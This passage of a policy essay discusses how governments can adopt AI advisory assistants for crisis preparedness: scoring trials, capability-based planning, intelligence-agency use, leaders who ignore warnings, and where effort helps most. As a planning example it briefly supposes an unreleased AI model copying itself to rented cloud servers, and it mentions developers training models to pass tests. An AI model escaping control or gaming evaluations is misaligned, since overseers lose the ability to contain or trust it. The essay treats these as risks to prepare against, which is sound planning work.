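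Forethought's judgement about broad distribution depends partly on how much more foresight users can get by spending more money. Developers could measure this by running a cheap and an expensive version of the same assistant on the same questions each season and publishing the scores. If the expensive version began to outperform the cheap one, open access to the cheap one would no longer be enough, and public bodies might need to pay for computing so that courts, legislatures and poorer countries could keep up.

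## Getting assistants into use in time

Paying for computing won't help a ministry that first uses its assistant once a crisis has begun. Its staff won't know which questions the assistant answers well, and its lawyers may not have cleared the assistant to read secret reports. Buying the software can also take years. CIA director Ratcliffe (2026) said in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* that the agency used to take up to 24 months to acquire a new technology and at least nine more to assess its security. By then the technology was out of date. The CIA now aims to complete most purchases within six months.

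### Deciding what to prepare for

Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact, then prepare for the ones at the top. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that this works badly for AI because experts disagree widely about what will happen and when. Even a sensible ranking can mislead. Pandemic influenza topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, which happened with COVID-19.

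The alternative is to write scenarios that differ as much as possible, list what a government would have to do in each, and prepare the abilities that many of the scenarios require. Mengesha and colleagues cover concentration of power, loss of control over AI, and biological and cyber threats that involve AI. For each of these four threats, they combine three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, to get eight scenarios. Raters judge whether an ability would apply, whether the government could use it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and side effects.

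In a pilot, the researchers rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, so the results are illustrative. They judged that in the vast majority of cases a government could not use the ability in time without preparing it first. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule for setting priorities. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 abilities had no substitute, so the response would fail if any one of them were missing. Even an excellent assistant would be of little use to a government with no legal power to act on what it learned.

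### Preparing the institution

One of the researchers' examples is an unreleased AI model that copies itself to rented cloud servers. Planners can ask who would detect this, which agency would take charge, whom it should consult, and what law would let it order a shutdown. They can use the answers to identify which decisions an assistant should support. The hardest may be whether to shut down a cloud provider's machines before anyone has confirmed the report. The agency can set an action threshold for that decision in advance and list the questions the assistant would have to answer.

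Real crises are too rare to provide much practice, so the agency should also choose tasks that come up in ordinary weeks. Forethought advises people who want to automate their work to pick tasks that recur, have clear inputs and outputs, and are feasible for AI. Tracing a report to its original source is a good candidate.

Arranging data access takes longer. For the escaped model, the assistant might need the cloud provider's records, the developer's confidential safety tests and intercepted messages. Each has a different owner, who has to agree to share it. The data also have to be in a usable form, and Ratcliffe says the CIA has begun a "data sprint" to standardise its data and make them easier to find. Secrecy also limits who can see the assistant's answers. If the assistant has read an intercepted message, a summary it writes may be too secret to show to the AI company whose help the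 agency needs. A second copy of the assistant that never sees secret material would avoid this problem, but it would know less.

The agency can then run the assistant silently. Analysts and the assistant answer the same questions separately, and nobody acts on the assistant's answers. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is a public example of side-by-side forecasts. It lists forecasts from experts and the Metaculus community next to those of three AI forecasting companies, with the companies' reasoning. Those forecasts were made on different dates, which an agency should avoid because later forecasts benefit from more news.

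A silent trial has to last long enough to show a difference. Let d be the average gap between the assistant's Brier score and the analysts', and s the standard deviation of that gap from one question to the next. The gap reaches twice its standard error after about

n = (2s / d)²

questions. If s is 0.2, a gap of 0.05 takes 64 questions and a gap of 0.02 takes 400. At five questions a week, that is about three months or a year and a half, so an agency that waits for a crisis has waited too long. The developer may also replace the model during the trial. The agency should then run the old and new versions on the same questions for a while before switching, because the old record may not apply to the new model.

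Rehearsals test the people as well as the software. The organisers might plant a false report, then take the assistant offline for an hour. They should also vary the type of crisis. Of the 15 national planning scenarios the United States wrote, 12 concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of abilities it prepared. Mengesha and colleagues report that Britain's 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of its response capabilities and included a red team for the first time.

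Someone also needs authority to act. Some AI companies have made "if-then commitments", which specify a dangerous capability and the safety measure the company will take if a model has it. A government could write a similar rule for its assistant. For example, if the assistant estimates at least a 20% chance that the escaped-model report is true, the duty officer must phone the head of the agency within 15 minutes. Only the head or a named deputy can order a shutdown.

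Finally, the agency needs a way to work without the assistant, since the attack that causes the crisis may also disable it. A second model from another provider would help, as would printed contact lists and regular days when analysts work unaided.

Each step can fail without anyone noticing for months, but there are signs to look for:

| Step | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|
| Choose the decisions to support | Nobody can name a decision that the assistant is meant to inform |
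| Settle data access and secrecy | Staff paste documents in by hand, or the assistant relies on news reports when the agency has better information |
| Run it silently | Analysts see its answers before giving their own |
| Score it | Nobody knows how accurate the current version is |
| Rehearse | Every drill goes to plan |
| Name who may act | In a drill, two officials each wait for the other to decide |
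| Keep a fallback | An outage stops the analysis |

### Who uses assistants in late 2026

Intelligence agencies offer the clearest examples of assistants in use. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* describes the CIA's OSIRIS, a fairly basic epistemic assistant that uses language models to summarise large volumes of open-source material and lets analysts ask questions through a chatbot. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before, according to UjasusiBlog's *CIA’s First Fully AI-Written Intelligence Report* (2026). One of them had produced an intelligence report written entirely by a machine. The number of projects doesn't show whether the work was accurate or changed a decision.

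Other announcements are still plans. Ellis expects the CIA to build AI "co-workers" into all its analytic platforms within a couple of years, to help draft judgments, test conclusions and spot trends. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, wants AI to help its analysts search large collections of data. Its cybersecurity chief said tasks that now take days or weeks will be done "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*).

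The US Defense Department plans to use AI for more than advice. Under its revised principles for selecting battle targets, AI would initiate action while people monitor it, whereas a person now takes the first step, according to Insurance Journal (2026), which cites Bloomberg News. Ratcliffe says that at the CIA "only people can decide which path to follow", but also that the agency will take "smart risks" and correct course as it goes. That approach is reasonable for a tool that summarises news, but harder to defend for advice on an irreversible decision, because there may be no chance to fix a mistake.

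In September 2026 *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's professional journal, published *AI and Expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin. It describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating "their senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service. On that view, an analyst who gives the reading to an assistant delegates it a second time, so the minister should know which material no person has read. The same month, *Software-Defined Intelligence*, by Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, called for investment and policy changes, warning that American intelligence agencies could otherwise become obsolete before they realise it. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, in the journal's June issue, warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because the assessments sound authoritative. Both warnings can apply to the same agency, since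 it can adopt AI too slowly and still trust it too much.

Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* finds that intelligence agencies use AI almost entirely in secret and that British agencies are exempt from many of the rules. Outsiders can therefore check very little of this use, and public accounts probably miss much of it and most of the failures.

Examples elsewhere are more modest. The Pacific Disaster Center already uses AI to find and sort hazard reports. In 2024, the US State Department introduced an internal chatbot, StateChat, which helps staff draft and translate documents, a much smaller role than advising a foreign minister in a crisis. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that xAI and Google DeepMind have entered forecasting systems in ForecastBench. This shows that the companies can build good forecasters, but not that their executives consult one before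 releasing a model.

### The case for speeding development

Supporters of faster development start from the premise that most catastrophes would be mistakes. Finnveden, writing for Forethought, says that most of the risk of human extinction, and of AI taking power from people, comes from "unforced errors". He thinks the main danger is that people with power will underestimate the risk, since nearly all of them want to avoid both outcomes. If he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about an AI takeover, he would more than halve his estimate of its probability.

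This is one person's judgement, and it assumes that people who see a danger will manage to avoid it, which they may not. Fearon showed that two rivals can agree on every probability and still go to war because neither trusts the other's promises. AI companies could similarly agree that a race is dangerous and keep racing. Better information could prevent some catastrophes, but preventing others also requires enforceable agreements.

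Forethought argues in its essay on existential security that outside help might bring some AI applications forward by many months or even years, especially those that are hard to envision or have little commercial reward. It considers a gain of decades unlikely, because it expects companies to build most valuable applications fairly soon after they become feasible. Even a few months could matter if a protective tool then arrives before the danger it is meant to counter.

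Getting a tool into use a few months sooner helps most when the tool and the danger it addresses would otherwise arrive at about the same time. Suppose the gap between their arrivals follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 12 months. If each is equally likely to arrive first, bringing the tool forward by three months raises its chance of arriving first from 50% to 60%. If the tool was expected to arrive two years after the danger, the same three months would raise its chance only from about 2% to 4%.

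Forethought suggested in March 2025 that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, should already be focusing on AI applications of this kind, and that the right share could later exceed half. Both figures cover tools for negotiation, treaty monitoring and AI safety research as well as epistemic assistants. Forethought argues that the work is neglected and that many people can do it in parallel without anyone's permission, while political work often means competing for a few positions of influence. These are good reasons to move some people into the field, but they don't establish how many.

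### Leaders who ignore warnings

Accurate advice may not change what leaders do. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) argues that intelligence failures are inevitable and that the major ones come mainly from leaders' psychology, because leaders often dismiss correct estimates. An essay on the website E-International Relations applies this argument to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The president's intelligence brief of 6 August set out likely targets and methods, but the cabinet did not meet to consider a draft policy on al-Qaeda until 4 September.

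Being wrong once can also discredit someone who is right later. Betts gives the example of David Elazar, Israel's chief of staff in 1973. Israeli commanders thought an attack was more likely that May than in October, but none came in May. Elazar lost credibility and could not persuade his colleagues before Egypt and Syria attacked in October. A warning that works can also look wrong, because the attacker may call off the attack after losing the advantage of surprise.

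Betts is sceptical of the usual remedies because leaders have little time for them and they can create new problems. For example, a leader who is given several competing views can pick the most convenient one. An assistant that can argue any side in seconds could make this worse.

Failures can be inevitable and still become less common. Betts himself wrote that "marginal reforms may reduce the probability of error". An assistant could help with two of the problems he describes. He recalled that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, he never had time to read all the relevant analyses. An assistant could read them all and answer the question a leader has at that moment. The second problem is that a false alarm can damage an adviser's credibility, as it did Elazar's. It would do less damage to an assistant with hundreds of scored forecasts, though a leader might still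 remember only the false alarm.

Betts's argument fits Britain's delay over COVID-19, when ministers already had the worst-case figures, but not the Vincennes shootdown or the Soviet missile alarm, when the captain and Petrov received false information. Three cases are too few to show how common each kind of failure is, but they show that false information can be a problem, as well as leaders ignoring good advice.

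As a rough calculation, suppose mistaken beliefs cause half of the risk, an assistant corrects the belief in 30% of those cases, and leaders act on the correction 40% of the time. The assistant would then remove 6% of the total risk (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4). Doubling the share of corrections that leaders act on would help as much as doubling the number of beliefs corrected. Betts's objection is therefore a reason for supporters to work on rehearsals and advance commitments as well as accuracy.

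### Whether general models will overtake special tools

Alexander expects general-purpose models to match the best human forecasters by the end of 2026. He estimates that they trail specialised systems by about six months. He gives no calculation for this, but it is roughly in line with Metaculus's nine-month figure for scaffolding. Both estimates are about forecasting, mostly on short-term public questions, so they don't show whether a general model can work safely with secret files, trace ten reports to their common origin, or advise a minister who is committed to a bad plan.

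If the estimate is right, a team that builds a specialised forecaster and then stops will lose its advantage in about six months. If a crisis is equally likely in any month of the next five years, a six-month lead would help in only one crisis in ten. A team that moves its scaffold to each new model might stay ahead for much longer. It would have to keep up with new models, because Metaculus' *FutureEval* stresses that scaffolding has this value "only on top of the right model". Forethought accepts that the next generation of models may make such improvements obsolete, but thinks the improvements can still be worthwhile if they come at a critical time.

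Specialised systems' six-month lead over general models is much shorter than the time many institutions take to adopt anything. If the CIA cuts a 24-month purchase to six months, it saves 18 months, three times that lead. Under the old timetable, general models would have overtaken a specialised forecaster long before analysts could use it.

### Whether companies will build them anyway

Companies are already building good forecasters. Bridgewater has its own system, and Alexander notes that FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all offer conditional forecasts. A charity that paid for another general forecasting tool would probably add little.

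But companies have less reason to pay for work that mostly benefits others. A trading firm gains from accurate forecasts of share prices, but not from publishing a test that shows when its system fails. Few customers will pay to find out how well an assistant forecasts a disaster that may never happen, or whether it misleads users on rare, important questions. The objection is therefore convincing for ordinary forecasting but much weaker for testing advice on catastrophes.

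Finnveden proposes choosing projects on problems that more computing power alone would not solve and that companies do not already have strong reasons to work on. He thinks these include experiments to find which arguments help people reach the truth when answers are hard to verify, and using AI to write and resolve large numbers of forecasting questions. The experiments still look neglected. Work on forecasting questions looks less neglected than in 2024, since ForecastBench now generates many of its questions automatically, though these are not about catastrophes.

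### Whether the work speeds up AI itself

Training a model to forecast may also make it better at planning, research and persuasion. This spillover is worst in fields such as long-term strategy, where few past cases have known outcomes. Models usually need far more examples than people do. A method that let them learn good judgement from a few dozen cases would greatly improve these assistants, but it would also be a major advance in AI generally.

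In the earlier race between a protective tool and a danger, bringing the tool forward by three months raised its chance of arriving first from 50% to 60%. If the same work also brings the danger forward by one month, the chance is 57%. If it brings both forward by three months, the chance stays at 50% and everyone has three fewer months to prepare in other ways.

Nobody knows the real ratio, but it clearly differs between projects. An agreement to share data, a drill or a rule about who may order a shutdown does almost nothing to improve AI models. A scaffold for checking sources probably does a little, and a new training method could do a lot. Supporters can therefore answer most of this objection by choosing projects that do little to improve the models. The usefulness of assistants doesn't answer it, because a useful assistant could also help an AI company build more powerful systems.

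### Where extra effort helps most

There are four main ways to help, and they differ in how well they would survive the next generation of models.

| Way to help | What remains useful when a better model arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and data | Most of it, until models reach the top score | Developers may train their models to pass the test |
| Tools | Little, unless someone keeps updating them | Companies may build the same thing |
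| Adoption | Data agreements, trained staff, rehearsed procedures | Progress is slow and depends on a few officials |
| Places inside AI companies | Influence, for as long as the person has it | The employer can overrule them |

Good tests attract work from many teams. Forethought suggests that a prize for better benchmarks could do more than collecting data directly. The most useful tests would cover what companies neglect, such as rare events, conditional forecasts and subtle deception. A test of honesty or calibration also speeds up AI development less than a large training dataset does.

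A new tool makes sense when it serves a need that companies overlook, as Sentinel does, or when a simple early version would persuade others to invest. Sentinel's staff can switch to a better model when one appears and keep their sources and procedures.

Finnveden points out that people are more willing to invest in truth-seeking methods while they still expect those methods to support their beliefs. A minister may readily agree to fair rules for scoring an assistant and publishing its record before hearing an unwelcome forecast, but may resist them once the assistant has contradicted a favourite policy.

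Alexander thinks people in AI safety would be easier to persuade than politicians, and that automated forecasts could quickly inform their policy work and grants. These people would make good early users, although forecasters have a poor record on AI progress, the subject people in AI safety care about most.

A few people inside AI companies could have an unusually large effect. Forethought expects that, as AI does more of the research, decisions about where to use computing power will increasingly determine which applications improve. Companies also have their newest models before anyone else. Finnveden therefore wants to show AI companies and governments early what such assistants can do, so that they invest before their most important decisions. An employee could, for example, push the company to forecast the harms of each new model before its release and score the forecasts afterwards.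 However, few such jobs exist, and the assistant's advice may conflict with the company's commercial interests.

Of the four, adoption and tests of neglected abilities look like the best uses of additional people, because both keep most of their value when models improve and do little to speed up AI development. This ranking rests on reasoning about delays and incentives. An institution that already buys and tests software quickly might gain more from a better tool.
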